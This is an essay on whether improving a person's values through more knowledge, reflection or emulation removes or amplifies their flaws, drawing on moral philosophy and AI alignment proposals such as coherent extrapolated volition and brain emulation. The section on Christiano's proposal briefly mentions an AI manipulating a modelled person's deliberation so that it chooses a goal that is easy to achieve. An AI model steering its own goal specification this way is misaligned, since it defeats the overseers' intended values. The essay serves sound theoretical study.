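# Does Enhancing a Person's Values Remove Their Flaws or Amplify Them?

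## What does it mean to improve a person's values?

Several theories in ethics tie what is good for a person to what that person would want with more knowledge, clearer reasoning or a steadier mind. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have borrowed this idea and propose that a powerful system should serve what people would want after such an improvement. The usual argument for looking beyond present wants is that they can rest on mistakes. If someone wants to drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water, a helper who gives it to them will poison them.

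In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a man who mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. We can say that the man wants to drink what is in the bottle, but only because of a false belief, or that he wants gin and is wrong about where to find it. Williams concluded that on either description the desire gives him no reason to drink from the bottle, though it would explain why he drank. If he wants gin, nothing is wrong with his aim, and an accurate label would correct his mistake. Grudges, cowardice, vanity and a taste for cruelty are harder to correct this way, because a person can have them without holding any false belief.

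### From actual desires to an ideal advisor

Thomas Hobbes equated a man's good with whatever he desires. Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, objected that people often desire what they know to be bad for them, such as champagne that will disagree with them, or revenge when reconciliation would serve them better. They foresee the bad effects, but these are not "fore-felt", as Sidgwick put it, so the desire stays as strong as it was. An improved judge therefore needs to feel the effects in advance as well as predict them.

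Sidgwick also rejected the easier test of whether the person regrets the choice afterwards. Some conduct changes people's desires until they prefer a lesser good to a greater one, and a man may live out his days as "a contented pig" and never regret it. Sidgwick's alternative was to define a man's good on the whole as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, the consequences of every course open to him. He thought this definition was intelligible and free of any value judgement, but he preferred one that included a dictate of reason.

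Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, revised from the 1971 edition), applied the idea to whole plans of life. Some rules of rational choice eliminate weaker plans. For instance, a plan is better than another if it achieves everything the other does and more. Among the plans that remain, the rational one is the plan the person would choose with full awareness of the facts, no errors of reasoning and no misconception about what they really want. Rawls called this "deliberative rationality". The person may also ask where their desires came from. Some desires arise from overgeneralizing or from accidental associations, and Rawls thought this especially likely of aversions formed when young. Learning of such an origin can weaken a desire but does not always discredit it. Rawls still counted an aversion with an unfortunate history as rational if it helped the person carry out a rational plan.

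Richard Brandt, whom Rawls credited for these remarks, turned the test into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the person repeatedly confronts a desire with relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt excluded prestige, evaluative language, reward, punishment and artificially induced relaxation, so that only facts and logic could change the desire. A desire that would not survive the treatment is irrational, and every other desire is rational. Brandt knew this had the odd result that desires learned too firmly in childhood to be dislodged pass the test. Sennett objects that an alcoholic who has lost his family, his job and his friends would then have a rational desire to drink, and suggests a separate class of non-rational desires, which, like this craving, survive a full and vivid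 grasp of the facts.

All these accounts depend on what the improved person would want or choose, but improving people changes their needs. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the showing times, but a fully informed version of that person already knows them and has no wish to look. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose improved self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The improved self's desire for hard problems has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well. Philosophers call the general mistake the conditional fallacy. It occurs when a definition refers to how things would be under altered conditions, and the alteration itself changes what the definition was meant to capture.

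Later theorists responded by defining a person's good in terms of what an improved version of that person would advise. Railton, in *Le réalisme moral* (2016), the French translation of his 1986 essay "Moral Realism", begins with an actual person, A, and imagines an improved version, A+. This A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and never errs in choosing means to ends. A's good is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place, rather than what A+ wants for himself. The post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents this wording as a deliberate attempt to avoid the fallacy. Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse and that clear liquids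 would help. He therefore wants Lonnie to want clear liquids, even if he is not thirsty himself.

Philosophers call accounts of this kind ideal advisor theories, and their weak point is the advisor's motive. Shemmer gives the example of John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. His wish reveals something about his own aims but very little about the neighbour's good, and an improved self's wishes might reveal just as little about the actual self's good. The advice is worth having only if the advisor feels goodwill. A theorist cannot just stipulate benevolence, because being benevolent means wanting someone's good, which is the notion the theory was supposed to define. Connie Rosati, whose objections Shemmer reviews, adds that full information would change a person so much that the process might introduce repugnant traits. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's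 Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that an improved self's love of music gives an actual self who feels nothing for music any reason to go to a music festival.

These theories are also limited in scope, which is easy to miss when people put them to new uses. Sidgwick considered only what a man desires for himself, not what he wants benevolently for others. Railton calls his subject non-moral good, and Rawls has a separate theory of what is right. None of them presented the improved self as a kinder or more just person, so an ideal advisor could advise a selfish man very well on how to live selfishly.

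### Idealization and extrapolation

Theorists define the improved person in two ways, by idealization and by extrapolation. Idealization starts by describing better conditions, such as full information, perfect logic or unlimited speed of thought, and replaces a person's actual attitudes with those they would have under those conditions. Extrapolation starts with the person as they are and follows a specified process of learning, thinking or growth wherever it leads. An extrapolated person need not be ideal in any respect, since ten years of reading could leave someone better informed and more bitter. Railton's A+ is an idealization because Railton describes A+ without saying how A would become him. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses extrapolation in his idea of "extrapolated volition", which is roughly what someone would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person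 they wished to be.

Whether a theorist idealizes a person's values or extrapolates them affects what happens to the person's flaws. A theorist who idealizes can describe the person without a flaw, but then has to explain why this improved version still speaks for the original person. In an extrapolation, the flaw is present from the start and can influence every step. For example, vanity can affect which criticisms of himself a man takes seriously, and resentment can affect which grievances he thinks deserve more thought.

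Railton describes a modest, everyday process of the same kind. Lonnie gives in and drinks the milk, feels worse, happens to buy a bottle of 7-Up, and recovers. After several such trips he wants clear liquids whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without understanding why. Railton thinks people's desires often drift towards their interests this way, but he warns that the process is unreliable and that some people never discover their most basic interests. It works on Lonnie because he suffers from his own mistake. A person whose flaw mostly hurts others gets much weaker correction from experience.

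### Kinds of flaw

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists eight people whose present attitudes seem open to correction. Each has a different kind of flaw.

| Person | Present attitude | Kind of flaw | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred | Wants his puppy to be happy, though the "puppy" is a robot with no consciousness | Factual mistake | Learning what the robot is |
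| Betty | Feels passionately about a cause, out of a desire to impress a friend and fit in | Lack of self-knowledge | Seeing where the passion comes from |
| Cindy | Tries to raise average well-being and has not followed the theory to its odd implications | Unexamined argument | Learning the implications, after which she would aim at total well-being |
| Denny | Leans towards buying a grand piano, knowing that the $10,000 could save several lives | Lack of vividness | Imagining or witnessing what saving those lives means |
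| Ernesto | Lies trapped by a boulder and does not want to cut off his hand, though he will otherwise die | Weak will | Stepping back and reflecting calmly |
| Francene | Prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, and pays for each swap | Incoherence | Noticing that she keeps losing money |
| Giovanni | Condemns letting a child drown to save a suit, accepts buying a suit instead of saving a distant child, and sees no moral difference | Inconsistency | Giving up one of the three beliefs |
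| Harriet | Feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer | Vicious desire | Her own wish not to feel it |

Alfred, like the person with the bleach, makes a straightforward mistake about means, and Carlsmith regards him as basically the only one of the eight who does. Denny already has the figures but lacks something closer to Sidgwick's fore-feeling, applied to other people's lives. Ernesto and Harriet each have conflicting attitudes, and improving their values means letting one attitude override the other. Carlsmith doubts that the facts alone can determine which one should.

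Consistency is no better a guide to which changes would improve a person's values. As Carlsmith describes him, Giovanni would give up the belief that the two cases are morally alike. He would go on buying suits and condemning anyone who let the nearby child drown. He could become just as consistent by giving his money to distant children, or by deciding that it is acceptable to let the nearby child drown.

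Ernesto's reluctance is an example of hesitation, which here means any doubt, guilt, reluctance or aversion that delays or blocks an act the person otherwise favours. His hesitation may kill him, but other hesitations tend to stop people from doing wrong, even when people can't justify hesitating. In that sense, they are moral safeguards. Calm reflection that can rid a man of his horror at cutting off his own hand might also rid him of his horror at hurting somebody else.

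### By whose standard is it a flaw?

Harriet disowns her sadism, so we can call it a flaw based on her own attitudes alone. But even if she enjoyed it and, after long thought, approved of it, her co-worker would still have reason to complain.

One standard is that a trait is a flaw if the person disapproves of it after thinking it over. Another is that it is a flaw if the people who have to live with its effects have a complaint against it. Many philosophers also believe in a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and by that standard everyone involved could be mistaken about whether a trait is a flaw.

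David Hume's "sensible knave", as Railton retells him, shows how much a person's own reflective view, the claims of other people and any independent moral truth can differ on whether his values need improving. The knave cheats, steals and breaks his word when it suits him. He grants that this is unjust and asks why he should care. He can tell just institutions from those that merely look just, and he is pleased to be free of the myth that justice is its own reward. On his own reflective view he has nothing to correct, but the people he robs see a serious flaw. Suppose his neighbours also pay him to help drive an innocent family out of the village, and he keeps the money and stays at home. He is satisfied with himself. The neighbours complain that he cheated them, while the family is glad that he broke his word, so other people's claims conflict with each other too. If there is a moral truth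 independent of them all, he was presumably right to stay at home, whatever it implies about his motives.

The standards a theorist can use depend on the theory. Railton is a moral realist who holds that moral requirements can apply to someone who has no reason to obey them, so he can call the knave unjust without finding any fault in the knave's reasoning. Carlsmith examines a different view, on which things have value for an agent only because the agent's idealized self would favour them. People who hold this view can't appeal to an independent moral truth, so they must accept that a perfectly coherent agent bent on maximizing suffering need not be making any mistake relative to its own values.

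### Removed, preserved or amplified

Improving a person can remove, preserve, or amplify a given flaw. The flaw is removed if it no longer shapes what the person wants or does, as when Alfred finds out about the robot. It is preserved if it still influences the person about as strongly as before, like the alcoholic's craving under Brandt's treatment. It is amplified if it governs more of the person's conduct or does more harm than before.

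A flaw can do more harm even if the person's values don't change. Carlsmith describes Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written one goal, to maximize paperclips, into a fixed slot in its design. They can increase its knowledge and intelligence as much as they like without changing that goal, which gives Clippy more power to act on the same values. Betty is the reverse case, because she loses her enthusiasm for the cause and gains no new ability to pursue anything else.

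If Harriet's wish to be rid of her sadistic desire prevails, her values change and her co-worker is safer. If she gains only intelligence and a sharper understanding of people, she can act on the same desire in subtler ways. Reflection could also make her more likely to act on it, even if her abilities stayed the same. If she became convinced that her guilt came from a wish to fit in, as Betty's enthusiasm did, she might discard the guilt and act on a desire she had always held back.

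It is often hard to tell a change in a person's values from a change in their power. Carlsmith assumes that people have nothing like Clippy's slot, and that their beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together. More knowledge will therefore tend to change what they want as well as what they can do, and someone who sees only their conduct may not know which has changed. Whether a change removes a flaw or amplifies one also depends on the standard used to judge it. If the knave once refrained from stealing because he believed justice was its own reward, then he removed a flaw by his own reflective standard when he gave up that belief, but the people he went on to rob would say he had amplified one.

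## How would an AI work out what an improved version of someone wants?

An AI built to act on the advice of a person's improved self needs a procedure for working out what that advice is, even though a philosopher can define the person's good by that advice without giving one. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, sketched a procedure for a future AI far more intelligent than people. He meant the AI to serve all of humankind by acting where the extrapolated wishes of many individuals agree, but what happens to any one person's flaws depends mostly on how the procedure extrapolates that person's wishes.

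### From a decision to a volition

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it's in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his "decision", and the sense in which he wants box B his "volition". Fred's volition is easy to work out here, because the improved Fred differs from the real one only in knowing where the diamond is.

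For harder questions, an AI would have to model a Fred who has changed much more. Suppose he is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and we ask what code he would want a friendly AI to run. He would need years of education before he could answer. He would meet moral questions that he can't yet frame, and he might give up many of the beliefs he grew up with. Small accidents in his education could lead him to write quite different programs. But some of his present wishes already apply, such as not wanting a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

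Yudkowsky calls the process that leads from a person to their volition a "dynamic". The AI starts with a complete readout of Fred's brain, or an approximate model of his mind, and adds whatever else it knows, such as which box holds the diamond. Then it does "something complicated" and arrives at an estimate of what Fred would want. Yudkowsky points out that calling a process a volition-extrapolating dynamic doesn't make it one, since a programmer could replace Fred with a potted plant, read Fred's wishes off its waving leaves and use the same name.

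Three of the changes in the dynamic apply to a single mind. In the first, the person knows more, as when Fred learns about box B. In the second, the person thinks faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week of thought, see and prefer a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends this change to include thinking better, for example with more neurons. In the third, we become "more the people we wished we were". Everyone would change parts of themselves if they could, and the AI takes those wishes into account.

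Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later wiki article on the proposal, lists slightly different changes for one person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of goodness of heart, might stop after a printout of their emotions showed a lot of bitterness towards people who wear such shoes. The article concedes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control the others.

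In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI asks Fred whether he wants a given desire to count before it works out what his extrapolated self wants. This rule matters more for flaws than extra knowledge or faster thinking does, because it can exclude a desire that isn't based on a mistake.

The AI copies the whole mind, or as much of it as it can model, and alters the copy's knowledge, its ability to think and the traits the person disowns. The programmers choose the first version of this process, the person's wishes then guide it, and eventually it can rewrite itself. Yudkowsky hoped that rewriting itself would let a merely satisfactory first version correct the programmers' errors. He also acknowledged that different satisfactory versions might settle into different final definitions of volition, in which case some of the programmers' choices would last.

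### Spread, muddle and distance

An extrapolation can go wrong in several ways. Yudkowsky proposed three measures of these problems, but he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Spread is how unpredictable the volition is. You may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on quantum randomness, unknown facts or calculations nobody could finish. Muddle is how far the volition contradicts itself. Your volition about bananas is muddled if you would not want one once you had it, but would complain indignantly if you didn't get one. Fred's volition about the diamond is also muddled if he refuses to consider that it might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty.

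Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person. It is short if the person would readily agree, as Fred would about box B. It is medium if the person would need a lot of education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. It is long if the present person would find the volition incomprehensible. Yudkowsky imagines remote future selves who value cheesecake enormously, for no reason that anyone alive today could understand.

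If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Distance also weakens the case for acting, though Yudkowsky would give a distant self's warnings more weight than its demands. He would let humans act on only short-distance extrapolations of one another, because people are bad at extrapolating each other and too fond of interfering for someone else's good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands. Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same limit to a powerful AI. If a genie explains to Fred that his wish is fatal, then grants it because he indignantly insists, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between that and shooting him.

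None of these measures shows how good or bad a volition is. A man with a settled, simple wish to hurt his brother scores low on all three. If he were torn over whether to forgive his brother, he would score higher on spread and perhaps on muddle. A wish to be a better person can also lower or raise spread. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer, so spread falls. But spread can rise if someone is undecided about what kind of person to become, because that one uncertainty can affect millions of later choices.

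### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky works through one moral flaw in detail. Fred has decided to murder a man called Steve, and explains that Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds the following:

- Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill.
- He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope of living without hatred will deepen over the years, even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth.
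- He wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and everything he says about protecting people is rationalization.
- If his hatred diminished, he would repudiate the desire to kill and be horrified at his earlier self.

Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. He classifies this conclusion as medium distance, but suspects that we would call it short distance if people routinely modified their own minds. Fred's regret after losing his hatred would then seem as ordinary as his regret after opening the wrong box.

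Better information about Steve would probably not rid Fred of the desire. If the AI showed Fred that Steve has never hurt anyone, Fred would presumably find another excuse, because his belief about Steve isn't what causes the desire. The AI drops the desire because Fred has a standard that condemns its real cause, and a strong, lasting wish to be rid of that cause. The standard and the cause conflict, and the AI uses Fred's own wish to decide which should prevail.

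Now suppose that Fred approves of his hatred. He thinks it is a good reason to kill Steve, and he doesn't want to become gentler. A Fred with less hatred still would not want Steve dead, but this proves very little. A Fred who loved his children less would reject his plan to save for their education, and nobody would infer that he really wants to neglect them. What Fred would want after a change bears on his volition only if he wants the change, and this Fred doesn't. When the AI checks whether he wants his hatred to count, it finds that he does.

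The killing therefore stays in his volition, and it does well on Yudkowsky's measures. The distance is short, since Fred would readily agree with the result, and there is less muddle because his beliefs no longer conflict with his motive. Faster thinking would help him find a simpler way to kill Steve, just as it helped with the banana. The procedure that removed the first Fred's flaw would thus amplify the second Fred's.

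More knowledge and argument might still change Fred's mind, as with the Capulets, but that depends on his psychology, and the procedure does not guarantee it. Yudkowsky would not kill Steve for either Fred. He said he need not help anyone in ways that conflict with his own ethics, and that he raised the case only to ask what would count as helping Fred. He hoped extrapolation would bring out what is best in human nature, but added, "I'm not sure about this part."

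### A parliament of one person's selves

Fred's case assumes that the AI ends up with one improved Fred. Philosophers had already attacked a similar assumption in ideal advisor theories, and their objections began to matter in practice once people proposed building machines on such theories. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), for example, Muehlhauser and Helm recommended "ideal preference" theories of value as promising for very advanced AI.

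The one-person version of Yudkowsky's proposal is called Personal CEV, where CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition. It is a way for an AI to find out what someone values, and it can be useful even if it is only roughly accurate, whereas an ideal advisor theory is a definition and so has to give a plausible answer in every case.

David Sobel raised four objections to ideal advisors in 1994. One is that people's outlooks change over the years, so each person has many possible improved selves, one for each moment of life, and these may give conflicting advice. Picking one looks arbitrary, and combining them requires some way to weigh their opinions.

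Two more objections concern how an advisor could learn what different lives are like. Sobel argues that nobody can judge certain lives without living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. He thinks the most plausible solution is for the advisor to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life from a new outlook may be very unlike living it, so the advisor might still judge it badly. The process might also drive the advisor insane. A theorist could require the advisor to stay sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to the original person would do so.

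Sobel's remaining objection is that the advisor might decide the actual person would be better off dead. An advisor used to near-perfection could see an ordinary human life much as we would see our own life after severe brain damage, and judge it by how far it falls short.

One model of Personal CEV uses a parliament, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for people unsure which ethical theory is right. The AI simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times in the person's life and following different paths of development. Some of these versions join the parliament, where they combine their many voices into one decision by voting and trading with one another. No version undergoes amnesia, so the model also avoids the worries about distorted memories and madness. It has no clear answer to the objection that an improved version might judge the person better off dead,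 because the members might all look down on ordinary life.

Despite these gains, no member has lived every possible life, so if Sobel is right that some lives have to be lived to be judged, each member will misjudge some of them. That would probably mean the members' judgments can't define a person's good, but an AI looking for a reasonable estimate might tolerate the errors. The simulations might also be accurate enough to count as people, in which case the designers would have obligations to them.

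Yudkowsky has suggested an answer to the "better off dead" objection. People feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain, and psychologists can exploit this to give them circular preferences. An AI would have to replace such reactions with consistent judgements of outcomes anyway, and an advisor who judged outcomes would not experience the actual person's life as a terrible loss. Yudkowsky also doubts that living a life is the best way to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. He would prefer an advisor who judges possible lives by his present values. The addict's opinion would then not count, but the possible lives of someone who is now vain or vengeful would be judged by those standards.

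In the parliament, the AI makes many copies of one mind and changes each through a different course of life. The designers choose the courses and decide who gets a seat. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, most members picked at random would be insane, and the same applies to milder flaws. If a man was cruel for one bad year, his other selves will probably outvote the cruel one, but if he has been bitter since childhood, most of them will probably be bitter too.

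Even a small minority can be dangerous, depending on what happens when the members fail to agree. In Bostrom's original version, each member then has a random chance of becoming dictator. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the problem with this, in a note added to Arbital's article in 2023. If one member in a hundred sincerely wants to create hell for everyone else, and the others value heaven at 1, getting nothing at 0 and hell at −100, they can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 from the lottery, slightly worse than getting nothing. They would do better to give the cruel member everything in return for being spared hell. Yudkowsky considers the example more than enough reason not to use the lottery as the starting point for bargaining. The note is about a whole population, but one path of development in a hundred might also turn a single person cruel.

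### Letting a modelled person deliberate

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to replace Yudkowsky's "something complicated" with an exact definition. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what is valuable instead of a list of values.

The proposal combines two ideas, which Christiano later described in a reply to the question *What is paul-boxing?*. The first is to find the simplest model of a particular person that is consistent with all the recorded inputs and outputs, roughly what the person perceived and how they responded. The second is to put the modelled person in a favourable hypothetical environment, with a very powerful computer to help them think, and adopt whatever values they eventually decide on. Christiano calls this "explicit" extrapolation because it relies on what the person would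 do in a particular situation.

Written out in full, the definition is a computer program that outputs a single number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. The program would take far too long to run, so the AI would have to reason about the program's output without running it, as a mathematician can reason about an infinite sum without adding up the terms.

Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Its precision made it easier to criticize. One critic worried that the AI might find a way to influence the hypothetical deliberation so that the modelled person chose a goal that was easy to achieve. One reply was that the AI would have no such influence if the modelled person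 ignored the AI. Christiano came to worry that an AI could become capable enough to acquire power but still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition.

The designers copy Fred's mind as well as his record allows and change only his situation. They choose the environment, and Fred decides everything after that, including what to do about his hatred. The Fred who wants to stop hating might spend his long deliberation learning how, or he might use the computer to build a better case against Steve. Having company could affect which he does. Yudkowsky had warned against extrapolating the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell", partly because other people help to make us nicer. A favourable environment containing only Fred and a computer would be very like that cell.

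The model could also leave out a flaw that Fred has never had the chance to show. Christiano responded to the worry that a slightly wrong model of a mind would be useless by arguing that errors produce bad predictions, which make wrong models easier to rule out by observing the person. That works for traits that have affected Fred's behaviour. But if he has never had power over anyone, his behaviour may fit both a model in which he would use power kindly and one in which he would abuse it, and the simpler of the two may be wrong.

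In a related proposal, Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of an outcome as how good someone would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI could also apply this test directly to its own possible actions. The reflecting person would then need to be only as wise as the AI about the consequences, since the AI can't act on consequences it can't foresee. This requirement is much easier to meet than being fit to decide the entire future. But it only concerns wisdom about consequences, so the Fred who approves of his hatred could meet it. He could know exactly what would follow from Steve's death and still judge it good.

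### Uploading with more steps

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025) relies even less on correcting the person. It centres on an emulation, a computer model of a particular mind that is accurate enough to think and choose as that person would. Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, begins with a thought experiment in which someone scans your brain and runs the copy at high speed. The copy would be more capable than you, but it would also care about most of the things you care about and would probably wish you well. So a more capable agent could, at least in principle, be closely aligned with a less capable one. Wyeth hypothesises that emulation is sufficient for this kind of alignment and essentially necessary for it.

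| Claim | What it means | How firmly Wyeth holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original | Confidently |
| Strong upload sufficiency | Near-perfect alignment between emulation and original is possible, even with the emulation acting purely for the original's earlier desires | As approximately true of some people but not all |
| Weak upload necessity | It is very hard in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person unless it is built around an emulation of them | As part of the overall hypothesis, having seen no other convincing plan |
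| Strong upload necessity | No successor can be perfectly aligned with a person unless it is an emulation of them | As reasonably plausible, with a decent chance of holding for nearly everyone |

Wyeth gives two arguments that emulating the person is necessary. The first is that people's values refer to themselves. Wyeth wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and would not be satisfied if someone else solved them. The second is that preferences may be about as complex as the mind that holds them. If an AI learned someone's preferences well enough to act on them in all sorts of unfamiliar situations, Wyeth expects that its model of the person would have grown into an emulation. A commenter objected that any powerful program would build a detailed model of the people it dealt with, whether or not it was on their side. Wyeth replied that having such a model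 is different from making it central to one's decisions. Wyeth allows for exceptions, such as a completely selfless altruist, for whom an emulation of another altruist might work just as well.

The "more steps" are for people who can't scan a brain. A program would learn to imitate the person by predicting what they do in many circumstances. Wyeth would make this easier by supplying data from the person's brain. The program could then read off a choice the person had just made instead of predicting it, so the brain data should be increasingly out of date as training goes on. Wyeth also insists on training the program from scratch, because a large existing model might start with abilities well beyond the person's.

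One serious objection to learning by imitation, which Wyeth takes from Yudkowsky, is that predicting what someone will do is harder than being that person, just as an actress needs skills her character lacks. A program good enough at prediction might therefore contain something more intelligent than the person, which might not behave like the person in new situations. Wyeth accepts the argument but thinks rich enough data could make prediction about as easy as emulation. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject several arguments that a program trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including some of Yudkowsky's. Wyeth is less optimistic about very large neural networks and thinks safe imitation will take deliberate work.

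Another critic pointed out that people keep learning all their lives, while a program trained only to imitate them does not. If its designers add continual learning, the arguments that pure imitation is safe no longer apply to it.

If it all works, the emulation keeps Fred's hatred, his belief that hatred never justifies killing, and his habit of making excuses. Its developers change how fast it runs and the world it lives in. The emulation then makes its own changes, at first by writing software tools and later, Wyeth hopes, by becoming more rational. Without deliberate countermeasures, it would also tend to drift away from the original Fred. Wyeth suspects that strong sufficiency would usually decay into weak sufficiency, and sometimes into something worse.

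One commenter expected a fast copy to diverge quickly, because the commenter's own values had changed over the previous ten years. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the way their values change. Another commenter suspected that about 70% of this endorsement is tautology, because people judge the change by the values they ended up with, and about 20% is a habit of justifying past decisions. Only the remaining 10% would reflect changes that the earlier self would have approved of. If that is roughly right, an emulation's approval of what it has become is weak evidence that its original would approve.

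Wyeth's plan aligns each emulation with one person, whatever that person is like. A commenter described meeting a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and argued that an AI perfectly aligned with someone like that would be as dangerous as a rogue machine. Wyeth considered this a much smaller risk than unaligned AI. He plans to emulate more than ten people, and perhaps eventually everyone, so that the rest could band together and enforce norms against the worst, as people do now. He would also select the first few batches carefully. Another commenter doubted that norms would hold, because the owner of a private server could abuse the emulations on it without anyone noticing, and the emulations could not revolt. Even if Wyeth is right about the norms, they would only restrain the executive's emulation without changing its values.

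## Does better thinking correct moral errors or defend them?

Ideal advisors, long deliberations and fast emulations all give a person more knowledge, more time or a sharper mind, and rely on that person to use them well. Yudkowsky's first Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but tells himself that he is protecting other people. Better thinking could correct Fred's error by helping him notice that his evidence against Steve is poor, and that he began collecting it only after he came to hate Steve. It could also help him defend the error, if he sees that his excuse is poor and comes up with a better one.

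Nobody has enhanced a person enough to find out whether better thinking would correct their moral errors or defend them. Psychologists and economists have mostly compared people who already differ in ability, though a few have taught people something and looked for a change. Their studies often fail to separate intelligence, willingness to reflect, and knowledge, though a person can have one without the others. Intelligence is the capacity to solve hard problems when one tries. Willingness to reflect is the disposition to try, and to question the first answer that comes to mind. Knowledge is what a person has learned, such as statistics or moral philosophy. A brilliant person can be incurious about their own motives, and someone can know a lot of moral theory without ever applying it to themselves.

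### Intelligence and cooperation

Some of the clearest evidence for correction comes from games in which people can cheat each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, but a player who cheats a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with nothing. In a single round, cheating earns more whatever the other player does.

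Repetition can change this. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another one, and that the other player cooperates until someone cheats and then never cooperates again. Always cooperating earns an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). Always cheating earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is better if *p* is more than one half. At *p* = 0.75, for instance, cooperating earns an expected 12 and cheating earns 8.

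Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had people play repeated games in which they could profit by cooperating. The researchers compared pairs of groups that differed in one trait, such as intelligence, conscientiousness or agreeableness, but were otherwise very similar. They found that intelligence greatly increased cooperation in the long run. The effect was strong when players had to weigh a gain now against a loss later, as in the game above.

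This improved how people treated each other, but it may not have improved their motives. A completely selfish player who does the arithmetic, like Hume's sensible knave, will cooperate when *p* is 0.75 and cheat when it is 0.25. The more intelligent players may simply have been better at seeing what they would lose by cheating, as Railton's Lonnie learned from feeling ill after drinking milk. The experiment is good evidence that intelligence can correct short-sightedness, but weaker evidence that it corrects selfishness.

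The effect also depends on what players know about each other. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players how intelligent their partners were reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had less trust in partners of lower ability. They also tested the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to make the same choice but each has a different favourite. When the favourite was worth only a little more than the alternative, disclosure made coordination harder, because the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome.

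An enhanced person's situation would probably resemble this second kind of experiment, because they would know that their mind was far quicker than other people's, and other people would know it too.

### Reasoning hard only when it suits you

The best-known experiment suggesting that better thinking defends errors concerns factual questions with political overtones. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) examined why people persistently disagree about matters that science can investigate, such as the causes of climate change. People may disagree because many of them don't understand the evidence, in which case the best reasoners should disagree least. But people may also use evidence to protect their standing in a group, and then the best reasoners might disagree most.

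On the second explanation, people can be wrong without being stupid. A private citizen who is wrong about gun control is hardly harmed by the mistake, because one person's opinion has almost no effect on the law. But someone who disagrees with all their friends about it may lose them. So believing what one's group believes can serve a person's narrow self-interest, and a skilled reasoner has more ways of doing so.

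Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an imaginary study. In one version, the study compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. The table gave only the numbers of cities. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* illustrates this with similar figures, and the last column here adds the percentages.

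| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share of cities where crime increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with the ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without the ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

People tend to compare 223 with 75, which ignores the cities without a ban, or with 107, which ignores that many more cities had a ban. Both comparisons suggest that the ban increased crime. The correct method is to compare the share of cities in each group where crime rose. That share was smaller among the cities with a ban, so the table supports the view that the ban reduced crime.

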